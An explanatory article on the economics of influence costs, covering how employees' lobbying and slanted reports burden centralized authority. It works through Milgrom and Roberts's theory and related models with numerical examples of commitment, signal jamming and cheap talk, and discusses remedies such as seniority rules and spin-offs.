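# Influence Activities and Internal Politics as a Cost of Centralized Authority

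## What are influence costs?

Influence costs are the losses an organization bears because its members try to sway its decisions in their own favour. They include the effort members spend on influence activities such as lobbying, polishing credentials and shading or withholding information. They also include the poorer decisions that result and the losses from rules the organization adopts to limit this behaviour. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts developed the idea in the late 1980s and set it out in a chapter of Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990). They wanted to explain why some work is done inside large organizations, under a boss's orders, while other work is traded between independent parties, and why neither arrangement has replaced the other.

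### Coase's question

The problem goes back to *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), by the British economist Ronald Coase. Economists of his day described an economy coordinated by prices, in which skills and materials move to the uses where they earn more. Coase pointed out that this does not describe the inside of a firm, where a workman changes departments because someone orders him to, regardless of changes in relative wages. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production* (1991), Coase recalled how the puzzle had struck him as a student. Lenin had said that Russia would be run as one big factory, and many Western economists thought this impossible. Yet factories in the West, some of them extremely large, were already run by planning.

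His answer was that using a market has costs, which economists now call transaction costs. Buyers and sellers have to discover prices, negotiate, draw up contracts, inspect goods and settle disputes. An employment contract replaces many of these dealings with a single one, in which the employee agrees to follow directions, within limits, in return for a wage.

That explains why firms exist, but Coase also asked why one big firm does not carry out all production if organizing work under one direction saves money. He reasoned that a firm grows until handling one more transaction inside it costs as much as handling it on the market or in another firm. He thought costs rise with size partly because the person in charge uses resources less well as there is more to direct, which economists knew as diminishing returns to management.

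Diminishing returns limit the size of a firm but explain little about what goes wrong inside it. A large firm could leave its divisions alone and intervene only where that helps, a policy the economist Oliver Williamson called selective intervention. If this policy worked, a merged firm would do at least as well as the separate firms it replaced, and the limit would disappear. Milgrom and Roberts set out to explain why it does not work.

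### Incomplete contracts and the cost of bargaining

The analysis of influence costs starts from the gaps in contracts. When a supplier promises to deliver car bodies for the next ten years, no contract can specify what each side must do and pay in every circumstance. The parties will not foresee everything, and some things they do foresee are cheaper to deal with when they happen. Language is ambiguous, and finer distinctions can give the parties more to argue about. A court can enforce only terms that rest on facts that both sides know and the court can verify. Private information, which only one party knows and others cannot easily observe, therefore cannot go into the contract even when a good decision depends on it.

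Somebody therefore has to fill the gaps as events occur. Independent companies do this by bargaining, while inside a firm an authority decides. Milgrom and Roberts compared the costs of the two methods and attributed the weakness of markets to bargaining costs, which are the time, delay and failed agreements involved when independent parties negotiate.

Earlier theorists had instead emphasized investments that lose their value if a relationship ends. Their standard example was Fisher Body, which in the 1920s refused to build plants next to those of its customer General Motors. They argued that Fisher feared General Motors would force its prices down once the plants were built. Milgrom and Roberts asked what would happen if bargaining had no costs. In that case, whatever plant exists next year, the two companies will agree on the production plan with the largest joint gain. Because both can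 foresee this today, they will choose the plant site that makes the total gain largest, and General Motors will pay enough of the building cost to make up for what it is likely to extract from Fisher later. The threat of lower prices therefore affects how the companies divide the gain, but they still make efficient decisions. The proof assumes that neither company minds risk, that both hold the same beliefs about the future and that neither has private information. Under those assumptions, any waste has to come from the bargaining itself.

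A simple game shows how large that waste can be. Two people have one dollar to divide, and each names a demand, *a* and *b*. If *a* + *b* is no more than one dollar, each receives their demand; otherwise both receive nothing. An even split is one stable outcome. It is also stable for both to demand the whole dollar and get nothing, because neither could gain by asking for less while the other asks for everything. If the two are a buyer and a supplier, adding a second supplier who competes for the buyer's business eliminates nearly all the wasteful outcomes. The problem is therefore worst when two parties can deal only with each other, as is often the case after one of them has made a specialized investment.

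Private information can also prevent trades that would benefit both parties. A buyer who values a machine at eighty dollars may claim it is worth only fifty to her, hoping for a lower price. If the owner values it at sixty, he keeps it, and both lose the gains from a sale. Milgrom and Roberts cite a theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite that no bargaining procedure can avoid such losses when the parties are unsure whether a trade is worth making.

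Some sellers reduce these costs by using a limited form of authority. De Beers, which supplied between 80 and 85 percent of the world's diamonds in 1980, offered each invited buyer a box of stones at a fixed price, with no negotiation, and stopped inviting buyers who refused. Neither side then had to pay to examine every stone closely just to bargain well.

### Two costs of authority

Milgrom and Roberts use "centralized authority" to mean that a decision maker has a broad right to intervene in lower-level decisions and is largely immune from intervention by others. Within a firm, someone with this authority can decide case by case instead of following a rule fixed in advance. They can settle a dispute in an afternoon, when two separate companies might argue over it for months. But people can also use the power to intervene badly, in two ways.

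One cost of centralized authority is that the people who hold it may misuse it. Managers intervene unnecessarily because managing is their job. They may also have a personal interest in the outcome, like an executive who wants a position for a protégé or a park commissioner whose cousin owns the building beside an empty lot. They may take bribes. The bribe itself only transfers money; the loss comes when the official favours a worse supplier, or blocks a good project because nobody paid. All these problems come from the boss's character, ability or incentives, so a better boss could reduce or even eliminate them.

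Influence costs arise even under an honest and intelligent boss, because subordinates still care how decisions come out. Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, traced these stakes to the employment contract. Contracts usually fail to compensate workers for events and decisions that come after hiring, and changing jobs is costly. A decision that hardly matters to the company may therefore matter a great deal to the employees it affects, and they will spend working time trying to sway it. The boss cannot simply refuse to listen, because the same employees have information the boss will want when making the decision.

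### A contested promotion

Milgrom and Roberts sort influence costs into three categories, and a single promotion can produce all three. Suppose the head of a factory's maintenance department retires. Two supervisors, Ruth and Daniel, want the job, and a director who favours neither will choose between them.

The factory first loses effort. Ruth spends working hours on a certificate that will look good in her file but is of little use to the department. Daniel tries to find out what the director cares about and joins a committee the director sits on. He also puts off a worthwhile but risky overhaul, since a failure now would count against him. Meanwhile, work on the machines is delayed. Not all of this effort is wasted, since Ruth may learn something on her course. But each candidate decides how much to do based on how much it improves his or her own chances, and because only one of them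 can get the post, much of what Ruth does merely offsets what Daniel does.

The decision itself also suffers. The director has to ask the two supervisors how their teams have performed and which machines need replacing, because nobody else knows. Ruth describes the breakdowns her team repaired and leaves out the ones it caused. Daniel has noticed a fault developing on her side of the factory and keeps it to himself. The director expects some of this and discounts for it. Milgrom and Roberts grant that discounting may recover the truth where motives are plain and the facts simple, but it fails when motives are mixed or the facts are complicated. Their example is the United States Congress, which depends on the military for information about military budgets. Rivalry between the services, personal ambition and real concern for national security all lie behind the same requests. Even if Congress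 could separate the motives, it would still have to guess what the officers know. The director faces the same problem on a smaller scale, and may appoint the weaker candidate and replace the wrong machines.

After a few such contests the factory changes its rules. The longest-serving supervisor now gets the post, or candidates may not speak to the director while a post is open. Canvassing declines, but the factory will sometimes promote the less able person, and the director loses some honest advice along with the self-serving talk. Milgrom and Roberts count these losses as influence costs too, because the factory would not have chosen such rules without the problem of influence activities. This makes the total hard to observe. Influence costs may be high even in a workplace where nobody seems to lobby, because the rules may cause most of them.

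### Bureaucratic politics and rent-seeking

Sociologists had described this sort of behaviour well before economists modelled it. The best-known account is *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964) by the French sociologist Michel Crozier. AcaWiki's summary, *The bureaucratic phenomenon*, presents the book as an attack on the view, which Crozier traced to Max Weber, that organizations are efficient and largely rational. Crozier saw them as places where people negotiate over power. In the chapter *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, he called the bargaining strategies of individuals and groups an unusual starting point for explaining how an organization functions. The economist Robert Gibbons wrote in *Inside Organizations* (2009) that the model of influence activities Milgrom and Roberts published in 1988 echoes Crozier's informal arguments. The economists added a comparison between the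 cost of office politics and the cost of doing the same work through a market.

The idea of influence costs also draws on the theory of rent-seeking. In economics, a rent is a payment beyond what it takes to keep a worker or a resource in its present use. The online encyclopedia Econlib credits the idea of rent-seeking to Gordon Tullock, in 1967, and the name to Anne Krueger, in 1974. In *The Cost of Transfers*, Tullock (1971) argued that transfers of wealth are costly to society because people spend resources on obtaining them and on fending them off. Economists had tended to regard transfers as costless to society because one person gains what another loses. Tullock applied his argument to theft and war as well as to government redistribution.

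In *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, Krueger analysed competition for import licences. When a government caps imports, a licence to import becomes valuable, and firms compete for it. Some governments allocated licences in proportion to factory capacity. Krueger showed that an owner could then have good reason to build more capacity while existing machines stood idle, even if the total number of licences never rose. Where officials decided each case, firms paid for trips to the capital, moved their offices there or hired the officials' relatives. She estimated that rents were worth 7.3 percent of India's national income in 1964, and that import licences alone were worth about 15 percent of Turkey's national product in 1968. These are rough figures for the value of the rents, and Krueger did not estimate how much of that value was used up in competing for them. Econlib reports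 that Tullock later concluded, tentatively, that spending on rent-seeking in democracies is not very large.

A contest for a licence closely resembles the contest for the maintenance post, except that an official decides it instead of a director. Economists still tend to reserve the term "rent-seeking" for lobbying aimed at governments. Econlib explains that an employee who asks for a raise is not rent-seeking in this sense, and the employer is free to decide whether the employee's services are worth it. Milgrom and Roberts thought it a mistake to suppose that rents cause waste only when governments create them, and the first working-paper version of their chapter, Milgrom and Roberts (1987), *Bargaining and Influence Costs and the Organization of Economic Activity*, listed "rent seeking" among its keywords. An employer who loses money from bad decisions has a good reason to limit lobbying,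 but promotion contests still arise. Milgrom and Roberts argued that any centralization of authority, public or private, invites costly influence activities and too much intervention. They held that these costs have to be weighed against the benefits of authority, such as making some bargaining unnecessary, and did not conclude that authority is bad.

To show influence at work in government, Milgrom and Roberts quote George Shultz, a former Secretary of State, who complained in testimony that in Washington the debate never stops and people, himself included, never give up. He added that running a company, or even a university, was not like that. His comparison suggests that influence costs can be far higher in some organizations than in others.

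## Why can't an honest boss ignore lobbying?

In their chapter in Alt and Shepsle, Milgrom and Roberts argued that a boss often can't stop lobbying by promising to ignore it, because the boss will later have a good reason to break the promise. This applies even to an honest boss who cares only about the organization. If the boss can keep the promise, employees should stop lobbying once they learn that it gets them nowhere, and the boss can punish anyone who persists. Milgrom and Roberts assumed that organizations use this approach wherever they can.

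### A promise that is hard to keep

The difficulty comes from the order of events. By the time the factory director chooses a head of maintenance, Ruth has already earned her certificate, and ignoring it would not recover the hours she spent on it. If the certificate gives any clue to who would run the department better, ignoring it would also lead to a worse appointment. So the director reads it. Ruth enrolled because she could foresee this.

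The director could instead announce in advance that the post will go to the supervisor who gets the most work done, which would give both supervisors a reason to spend their time on the machines. Milgrom and Roberts used a promotion of this kind to show why such an announcement achieves little. Once the work is done, the people in charge would rather promote whoever looks best qualified by training and other credentials, since the best worker in the old job may not be the best person for the new one. Employees who expect this will work on their credentials anyway.

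Economists call a plan dynamically consistent if the planner will still want to follow it when the time comes. Neither a policy of ignoring influence nor Williamson's selective intervention is dynamically consistent. The boss lacks commitment, a way to bind herself in advance to a decision she will later be tempted to change. No contract can bind her in every circumstance, and as long as she can decide the rest as she thinks best, employees have no reason to believe she will disregard useful information.

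Selective intervention therefore takes more than good judgement, the authority to intervene and the wish to do so only when it helps. The boss must also be able to consider an intervention and reject it without changing how anyone else behaves. Her honesty and ability can't ensure this, because employees respond to the mere possibility of persuading her. Her authority to make good interventions also lets her make bad ones, so people will work to bring about the bad ones they would gain from and to stop those that would hurt them. She can avoid this by giving up some of her authority, but she will then have to forgo some good interventions too.

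Punishing lobbyists can also deprive the boss of information she needs. If the director punished Daniel for talking up the needs of his machines, Daniel might stop mentioning a machine that is about to fail.

### The two models of 1988

Milgrom and Roberts built this argument on two models from 1988. The first is in Milgrom's paper on employment contracts, where employees waste working time trying to sway decisions. Milgrom concluded that an efficient organization limits its managers' discretion, especially over decisions that greatly affect how employees fare relative to each other but otherwise matter little to the organization. Allocating offices is probably one such decision. A firm loses little by assigning them according to a fixed rule, while staff might spend weeks lobbying a manager who was free to choose. Closing a plant also matters a great deal to employees, but a firm that used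 a fixed rule to decide on closures could lose far more than it saved by preventing lobbying.

A fixed rule sacrifices little when the boss would have learned little by listening. The second model covers cases where she would have learned something. In their 1988 essay, Milgrom and Roberts assumed that only members with a personal stake in the decision have direct access to the information the organization needs. In their treatment of promotions, candidates can spend time producing output or building credentials. The firm wants to see the credentials because they help it choose, but this also leads candidates to spend too much time on them. Milgrom and Roberts allow that influence activities may help the organization as well as harm it, so the firm aims to discourage only the excess. It does this mainly by changing who takes part in decisions and what criteria it applies, and it pays people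 to spend their time differently only as a last resort.

### Why discounting does not stop the inflation

A boss who knows that reports are inflated can adjust for the exaggeration. This idea is older than the economic models. Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, traces it to Richard Cyert and James March, whose 1963 book described the firm as a coalition of people with conflicting goals. Cyert and March expected people to slant their reports when the information behind a decision is spread across an organization. They added that anyone who assumes such bias must also assume "interpretive adjustment" by the people who receive the reports.

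Adjusting for inflated reports keeps the boss from being fooled, at least in simple cases, but subordinates still inflate them. Powell (2013), in *An Influence-Cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries*, explains why. If the boss took every report at face value, a subordinate would have a strong incentive to inflate, so her trust would be misplaced. If she instead expects inflation and subtracts it, a subordinate who reports honestly is marked down anyway, and has to inflate just to be judged correctly. Economists call this signal jamming, meaning effort spent on improving the evidence about oneself even though the observer expects it and discounts for it.

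In Powell's example, two managers share responsibility for a product. One wants to advertise how durable it is and the other how new it is. Neither knows which message customers would prefer, so they commission focus groups. The manager who will not make the final decision may try to alter the wording of the questions, which takes time away from planning and supervision. The manager who decides will take slanted questions into account, but the other manager's time is still lost.

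### A worked example

The hypothetical numbers below make the size of the problem easier to judge. They follow the structure of Powell's model, reduced to one decision and one party that tries to sway it.

A division proposes a project, and the boss sets its budget. She measures the value of the project against the usual one, so the average value is 0 and a negative value means that the project deserves less than the usual budget. Values have a variance of 8, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The boss does not see the value itself. She sees

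report = value + noise + *x*

The noise is honest error, with mean 0 and variance 2, and *x* is the inflation that the division adds. The boss subtracts the inflation she expects and sets the budget at a fraction *w* of what remains:

budget = *w* × (report − expected inflation)

The firm loses the square of the gap between the budget and the project's value. The division gains *k*, its private stake, from every extra unit of budget, whatever the project is worth. Inflation of *x* takes time away from other work, at a loss of *x*²/2, so doubling the inflation quadruples the loss. Powell justifies a rising loss of this kind by pointing out that people give up their least productive tasks first.

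The division inflates until the gain from one more unit of inflation equals its cost. Each extra unit raises the budget by *w*, which is worth *kw* to the division. The cost of an extra unit is *x*, the amount of inflation so far, so it rises as the division inflates more. The division therefore stops at *x* = *kw*. The boss's discount doesn't affect this choice, because she subtracts the inflation she expects, whatever the division actually does.

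The boss then chooses her weight. By the time she has the report the lost work is in the past, so all she can improve is the budget. Her average loss from a wrong budget is

decision loss = 8(1 − *w*)² + 2*w*²

The first term is the cost of responding too little to real differences between projects, and the second is the cost of responding to noise. The best weight is 0.8, because once she has removed the inflation, 8 of the remaining 10 units of variance come from real differences in value.

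Suppose *k* is 2 and everyone knows it. The division inflates its report by 1.6 and loses 1.28 of work doing so. The boss subtracts exactly 1.6, so the inflation doesn't affect the budget she sets, and her decision loss is 1.6, as it would be with an honest division. The total loss is 2.88. On average the division gains nothing by inflating, but it would do worse if it reported honestly. The boss would still subtract 1.6, so the division's budget would come out 1.28 too low, and it would lose 2.56 to save 1.28 of work.

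Ignoring the report would end the inflation, but the boss would then have to give every project the usual budget, at a loss of 8. That is far worse than 2.88. She does best by committing to a weight between 0 and 0.8. Adding the lost work to the decision loss gives

total = 8(1 − *w*)² + 2*w*² + *k*²*w*²/2

and this is lowest at *w* = 16/(20 + *k*²), which is 2/3 when *k* is 2. The division then inflates by only 1.33. Lost work falls from 1.28 to 0.89, decision loss rises from 1.60 to 1.78, and the total comes to 2.67.

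The boss will not want to keep to a weight of 2/3, however, because breaking her word helps the firm. Once a division that expected 2/3 has sent its report, she can subtract 1.33, apply a weight of 0.8 and bring the firm's total down to 2.49. But a division that sees this coming will inflate its report by 1.6 from the start, and the total goes back to 2.88. A promise to ignore reports altogether would be even harder to keep. If a division believed that promise, it would not inflate its report at all, and the boss would then have an honest report that could cut her loss from 8 to 1.6.

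The larger the private stake, the more commitment is worth:

| Private stake | Weight on the report | Inflation | Lost work | Decision loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| any | 0 (ignore the report) | 0 | 0 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| *k* = 2 | 0.8 (best after the fact) | 1.60 | 1.28 | 1.60 | 2.88 |
| *k* = 2 | 2/3 (best commitment) | 1.33 | 0.89 | 1.78 | 2.67 |
| *k* = 4 | 0.8 (best after the fact) | 3.20 | 5.12 | 1.60 | 6.72 |
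| *k* = 4 | 4/9 (best commitment) | 1.78 | 1.58 | 2.86 | 4.44 |

Doubling the stake quadruples the lost work at a given weight. With a weight of 0.8, the boss's decisions are just as good at *k* = 4 as at *k* = 2, so an observer who looked only at the quality of her budgets would miss all of the additional lost work.

The example also supports Milgrom's conclusion about discretion. Suppose the boss must either use reports as she sees fit or follow a rule that gives every project the usual budget. Discretion costs 1.6 + 0.32*k*² and the rule costs 8, so the rule is better once *k* exceeds about 4.5. If wrong budgets did the firm half as much harm, the rule would be better once *k* exceeded about 3.2. A rule therefore becomes more attractive as the decision matters more to the division or less to the firm.

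Better information can even make matters worse. In Powell's model, more informative evidence leads to more influence activities, because the decision-maker gives it more weight. If the boss in the example buys a measuring system that removes all the noise, the weight that is best for her to give the report once she has it rises to 1. With *k* = 4, the division then inflates its report by 4 and wastes 8 units of work, so the total rises from 6.72 to 8, although every budget is now exactly right. She would be no worse off with no report at all. With *k* = 2, the same system helps, lowering the total from 2.88 to 2.

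A boss who deals with the same division every year can sometimes commit by building a reputation. With *k* = 2, breaking a promise to use a weight of 2/3 gains her 0.18 once. If the division never trusts her again, she loses 0.21 in every later year, so a boss who expects to stay for several years should keep her word. But this works only if the division can check which weight she used. In this example it can, by comparing its report with its budget. In a promotion, the losing candidate can rarely tell whether the director gave more weight to output or to credentials. Promotions to a given post are also rare, and the next director may not feel bound by the last one's habits.

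### When the boss does not know who is inflating

So far the boss has known the division's stake and could remove the inflation exactly. Now suppose that *k* is either 0 or 4, with equal odds, and that she cannot tell which. If she uses a weight of 0.8, a division with no stake does not inflate, while a division with a stake of 4 inflates by 3.2. She can subtract only the average, 1.6. On average, the budget is therefore 1.28 too low for the division with no stake and 1.28 too high for the other. This raises decision loss by 1.28², or 1.64, to 3.24. Lost work averages 2.56, so the total is 5.80. If she had known each division's stake, the average total would have been 4.16. The difference is due entirely to worse budgets.

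An unusually high report makes the larger stake more likely. But a division with a good project and no stake can report the same number as a division with an ordinary project and a large stake, so the boss cannot reliably tell them apart. She can fully undo the distortion only when she knows what the division wants and how much it will do to get it. Otherwise, some of the distortion remains in the budget. Congress faces the same problem with the military's budget requests.

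Frankel and Kartik (2019) studied a general version of this problem in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. In their model, people differ in how they would behave if nobody were judging them and in how readily they manipulate their behaviour to get a better result. The decision maker can't observe either difference. For example, a search engine wants to rank websites by relevance, but owners alter their pages to rank higher, and some are much better at this or care about it more than others. A high-ranking page may be relevant, or it may have a skilful or motivated owner. The more the ranking depends on the altered features, the less those features reveal about relevance.

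Frankel and Kartik compared two ways of setting the weight on such data. A decision maker can keep revising the weight to suit the latest data until it reaches a fixed point, where no further revision helps, or can commit to a weight in advance. They proved that the best commitment gives the data less weight than the fixed point does. In their numerical example, a decision maker who does not foresee any manipulation would use a weight of 1, and repeated revision would settle at 0.7. The best commitment might be 0.6. At that weight people manipulate less and the data become more reliable, so the decision maker would then want to raise the weight to 0.75 and has to resist doing so.

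The boss with two possible kinds of division is in the same position. A weight of 0.8 is no longer her best choice even after the fact, because uneven inflation has made the reports less reliable. If she keeps adjusting, she settles at a fixed point of about 0.68, with a decision loss of 2.59. If she commits to about 0.61, the loss falls to 2.51. Frankel and Kartik split this loss into two parts. The first is the loss that would remain even if she made the best possible use of the reports, and it falls from 2.59 to 2.44 because there is less inflation to confuse her. The second is what she loses by using the reports less than she should, and it rises from zero to 0.07. This second part is always tiny for a small enough step below the fixed point, because a weight close to the best one does almost as well.

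The gain in accuracy is small here, but it is a separate reason to commit. Frankel and Kartik's decision maker cares only about accuracy. With a known stake, that decision maker would gain nothing by committing, because a weight of 0.8 already gives the most accurate budgets. Milgrom and Roberts's boss also cares about the work people waste on manipulation. When she counts that work in the example with two kinds of division, her best commitment falls to a weight of 0.5, and the total loss is 3.75 instead of 5.80 with a weight of 0.8.

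Frankel and Kartik also point out that competition can rule out this kind of restraint. If one bank among many gives credit scores less weight than the data justify, it puts itself at a disadvantage, and borrowers go on manipulating their scores for the other banks. A boss who alone decides on a budget does not have this problem, because the division responds only to the weight she gives its report. She may not be able to resist giving the report its full weight, but if she can, the division will inflate it less.

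### When talk costs nothing

Influence takes effort in all these models, but much of office politics takes almost none. Daniel can tell the director in one sentence that his machines need replacing. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this kind of communication in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, an informed party sends a message that takes no effort to send and that nobody can verify, and the other party then makes a decision that affects them both. Economists call such messages cheap talk. Gibbons says Cyert and March anticipated both this model and the later work on influence activities.

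In a simple example, a division needs a budget between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely, and only the division knows the figure. The boss wants to give it exactly what it needs, but the division wants 10 more. She cannot believe precise figures, because if she did, the division would add 10 to its true need. Subtracting 10 from the request does not help, because the division would then add 20.

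A vaguer message can still be believable. Suppose the division says only that its need is "small" or "large", and the boss takes "small" to mean below 30 and "large" to mean above 30. She then sets the budget at the middle of the range, 15 or 65. A division that needs exactly 30 would like 40, which is 25 away from both budgets, so it is indifferent between them. A division prefers 15 if it needs less than 30 and 65 if it needs more, so it tells the truth, but the boss cannot distinguish a need of 35 from a need of 95. With this much disagreement, the division would not always report truthfully if there were three or more ranges. If it wanted 25 or more above its need, the boss could learn nothing from its messages.

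When messages take no effort to send, conflicting interests make them vague, whereas in signal jamming they lead people to spend effort on inflating them. Knowing the motive also helps the boss less. In the signal-jamming example, once she knew *k*, she could subtract the exact amount of inflation. Here she knows that the division wants 10 too much but still cannot recover the true figure, because nothing limits an exaggeration that takes no effort, so there is no fixed amount to subtract. A real contest usually contains both kinds of influence. Ruth's certificate took her months, and the director can estimate how much of it was for show. Her account of the breakdowns took her ten minutes, and the director may learn from it only that things on her side are roughly all right.

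Powell adds that losses in cheap-talk models depend only on how far apart the two sides' preferred decisions are, whereas losses in signal jamming also depend on how much the decision matters to the person trying to sway it. In Powell's model, a manager's effort to influence a decision is the product of how much he cares about it, how far his preferred decision is from the other manager's, and how much weight the evidence carries. Two people who want nearly the same thing can therefore lose little information when they talk, yet still waste a lot of effort trying to influence each other if both care intensely about the small difference.

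## How do organizations limit influence, and at what cost?

Lobbying is worthwhile only if someone stands to gain from a decision, can reach the person who makes it, and can expect that person to act on what they hear. An organization can reduce influence activities by changing any of these conditions. It can also take the decision away from the boss by fixing it in a rule or by moving the people concerned into a separate firm. All these measures have a drawback, because the people who lobby often have information the organization could use.

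### Fixed rules and seniority

Under a seniority rule like the factory's, what candidates do no longer affects who gets the post. The rule can also promote the less able person, a risk that matters little in a job that most people do equally well but a great deal in one where ability varies.

In Alt and Shepsle, Milgrom and Roberts applied the same reasoning to union contracts that govern layoffs and job assignments. These contracts may make the firm more efficient even though they stop managers from putting people where they would be most useful, because employees care intensely about these decisions and would otherwise spend a lot of effort trying to sway them. A union contract also has the advantage that managers can't drop it when it becomes inconvenient, as they could with a rule they made themselves.

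### Narrower pay differences

Narrowing pay differences between jobs reduces the work lost to lobbying, because employees personally have less to gain or lose from decisions. If the head of maintenance earned hardly more than a supervisor, Ruth and Daniel would have less reason to compete for the post. Employees also have less reason to resist change. But good people leave for firms that pay them more, and those who stay have less reason to work hard.

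The same trade-off applies to division managers. A manager whose pay depends on his own division's profits has a reason to ask for money that another division could use better. With weaker incentives, he would judge more fairly where the money should go, but he would also put less effort into running his division.

Milgrom and Roberts thought that Japanese firms of the 1980s combined several of these measures. The firms gave key decision makers jobs for life, kept pay differences small among people of the same age, paid senior executives relatively little and promoted largely by seniority. They also involved employees in decisions far more than such rules might suggest. Milgrom and Roberts connected the two, reasoning that employees have little temptation to slant their advice on a decision that hardly affects their jobs, pay or next promotions. This was their interpretation of how the firms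 worked, and they did not measure whether employees lobbied less.

### Closed doors

A firm can stop people from reaching the person who makes a decision, instead of reducing what they want from it. Managers may hold fewer and shorter meetings, or cut the staff who gather information for them. The firm can also conceal who will judge a case, so that nobody knows whom to lobby.

A closed-door policy keeps out useful information as well as lobbying. Powell notes that it makes continuous improvement programs hard to run. The policy therefore suits a boss who already knows most of what she needs to know.

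A closed-door policy, like any other promise to ignore lobbying, is hard to keep. Powell suggests several ways to make executives stick to it, though these would look like bad management to anyone who didn't know their purpose. Executives can overload their schedules or work far away from the people who want their attention. They can also leave decisions to sticklers whom nobody can persuade, or decide before the useful information arrives.

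A boss can also hire consultants so that she depends less on what interested parties tell her. But consultants cost money, and as outsiders they know less about the work than those parties do.

### Hurdle rates and separate budgets

Managers who worry about their record avoid risky investments that are likely to be profitable, as Daniel did when he put off the overhaul. Milgrom and Roberts cite work by the economists Holmstrom and Ricart on how a firm can counter this. The firm rewards managers for investment and growth in themselves, which offsets their fear of failure. Because this gives managers a reason to propose too much, the firm also sets a high hurdle rate, the minimum expected return a project needs for approval. As a result, the firm will turn down some good projects, and its managers may look for the wrong kind of investment.

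Some universities limit influence by making each school responsible for its own income and spending, apart from formula-based payments to or from the central administration. They call this policy "every tub on its own bottom". When the centre sets salaries, research support and teaching loads, professors can gain more by complaining that another school has it better than by raising money themselves. With separate budgets they still complain, but the centre can no longer easily move money between schools in response. The drawback is that it also can't easily make transfers that would benefit the whole university.

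### Limits on rulers

Milgrom and Roberts extended the argument to governments. They drew on the historians Rosenberg and Birdzell, who argued that limits on rulers helped trade and early capitalism grow in Western Europe. Courts began to give predictable decisions, and governments replaced seizures of property at the ruler's discretion with systematic taxes. A merchant who knows what he will owe has less need to seek the ruler's favour. Milgrom and Roberts also pointed to England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when constitutional limits on the state brought what they called spectacular economic gains.

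They explained caps on damages in American lawsuits in a similar way. As novel legal arguments succeeded more often, courts came to resemble an authority with wide discretion, and litigants spent heavily trying to win the sums now within reach. A cap reduces the amount they can win, but it can also leave a badly injured person with too little, just as strict rules may prevent a government from acting when it should.

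People can lobby over the rules themselves, and the stakes may be high because a general rule covers many cases. Milgrom and Roberts thought this problem manageable if people agree on a rule long before anyone can tell whom it will favour. The rule must then be hard to change, either because the process is slow or because it requires near unanimity. Otherwise the losers in each new case would reopen the argument.

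### Moving the boundary of the firm

A firm can also limit lobbying by turning a division into a separate company. This works because outsiders have much less power over a company than its own executives do. A court can order a polluting plant to close until it fixes the problem, while head office can do that and also replace the plant's manager. Courts and agencies have to justify their orders by a rule, they learn about a firm through written reports or formal hearings, and they mostly threaten to fine the company as a whole. An executive can question people informally and reward or punish them individually. After the separation, the division's staff therefore lose most of what they could have gained by lobbying head office.

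Influence costs help explain why companies often spin off subsidiaries that lose money. As long as a failing subsidiary belongs to a larger firm, its managers and staff can ask the firm to cover their losses instead of becoming more efficient or cutting back. Meyer, Milgrom and Roberts (1992), in *Organizational Prospects, Influence Costs, and Ownership Changes*, concluded that the prospect of decline and layoffs creates additional influence costs in firms with several units. People who may lose their jobs have more at stake than people competing for a slightly larger budget, and the other units have resources worth asking for. These additional costs would be smaller or absent in a firm that concentrates on one business. Meyer and colleagues used this to explain why firms sell poorly performing units and why the buyers tend to be firms already in related businesses. A unit may be worth selling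 even if the buyer has no better plan for running it, because the seller no longer has to deal with requests from its managers and staff.

The possibility of a sale can itself provoke influence activities. Fulghieri and Hodrick (2006) modelled a division manager who would lose personally from a sale and tries to make one less likely by making her division less attractive. This reduces the division's value while the firm still owns it. A sale also gives up whatever the two units gained from having a common boss, and they have to bargain if they continue to deal with each other.

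### Choosing rules and control together

Separate firms lobby each other too. For instance, customers press a supplier for early delivery slots or the best batches of its goods. Powell therefore treats the boundary of the firm and the rigidity of its rules as a single choice.

His model has two managers who depend on each other and care about the same two decisions. One manager can control both decisions, as in a single firm, or each can control one, as in two separate firms. The managers also choose between an open door and a closed one. With an open door, whoever decides sees evidence, which the other manager can distort. With a closed door, whoever decides relies only on what both managers already knew.

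With an open door, a manager puts effort *kw* into swaying each decision he does not control. The formula is the same as in the earlier example, but the stake *k* is now how much he cares about the decision multiplied by how far apart the two managers' preferred choices are. Suppose *kw* is 1 for both managers. If each controls one decision, each spends 1 unit of effort on the other's, and the lost work is ½ + ½ = 1. If one manager controls both, the other spends 2 units, and the lost work is 2²/2 = 2. The total effort is the same, but one manager now does all the lobbying, so he has to neglect important tasks as well as trivial ones.

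Powell gives the example of IBM, which reduced the independence of its personal computer division in 1984. The division's head then regularly spent several days a week at headquarters in Armonk, New York, dealing with internal politics and getting approval for his plans, while others handled many details of the business in Florida. IBM later changed its reporting structure. This left less room for such politics but, according to Powell, also contributed to IBM losing its early lead in personal computers.

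The advantage of giving one manager both decisions is that he may care more about them than the other does. Let *a* be how much he cares, *b* how much the other cares, *d* the distance between their preferred choices, and *v* the variance in the facts that remains once the evidence is in. The total losses in Powell's model are then:

one manager, open door = (*a* + *b*)*v* + *bd*² + 2*b*²*d*²*w*²

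divided control, open door = (*a* + *b*)*v* + (*a* + *b*)*d*²/2 + (*a*² + *b*²)*d*²*w*²/2

The first term is the loss from imperfect evidence, the second is the harm from decisions that one manager dislikes, and the third is the work lost to lobbying. Closing the door to lobbying removes the third term but raises *v* to its level before any evidence. The table applies these formulas to hypothetical numbers, with *a* = 1.2, *b* = 1 and a variance of 8 before any evidence.

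| Situation | One manager, open door | Divided control, open door | One manager, closed door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor evidence (*w* = 0.2), mild disagreement (*d* = 2) | 18.4 | 18.7 | 21.6 |
| Good evidence (*w* = 0.8), mild disagreement (*d* = 2) | 12.6 | 11.0 | 21.6 |
| Good evidence (*w* = 0.8), strong disagreement (*d* = 5) | 60.5 | 50.5 | 42.6 |

When the evidence is poor, it has little effect on decisions and is hardly worth distorting, so one manager should control both decisions. Good evidence makes lobbying worthwhile, and dividing control then works better. If the managers disagree strongly, even divided control leaves so much lobbying that they do better to block lobbying entirely. They should then give both decisions to the manager who cares more, because dividing control has no benefit once nobody can lobby.

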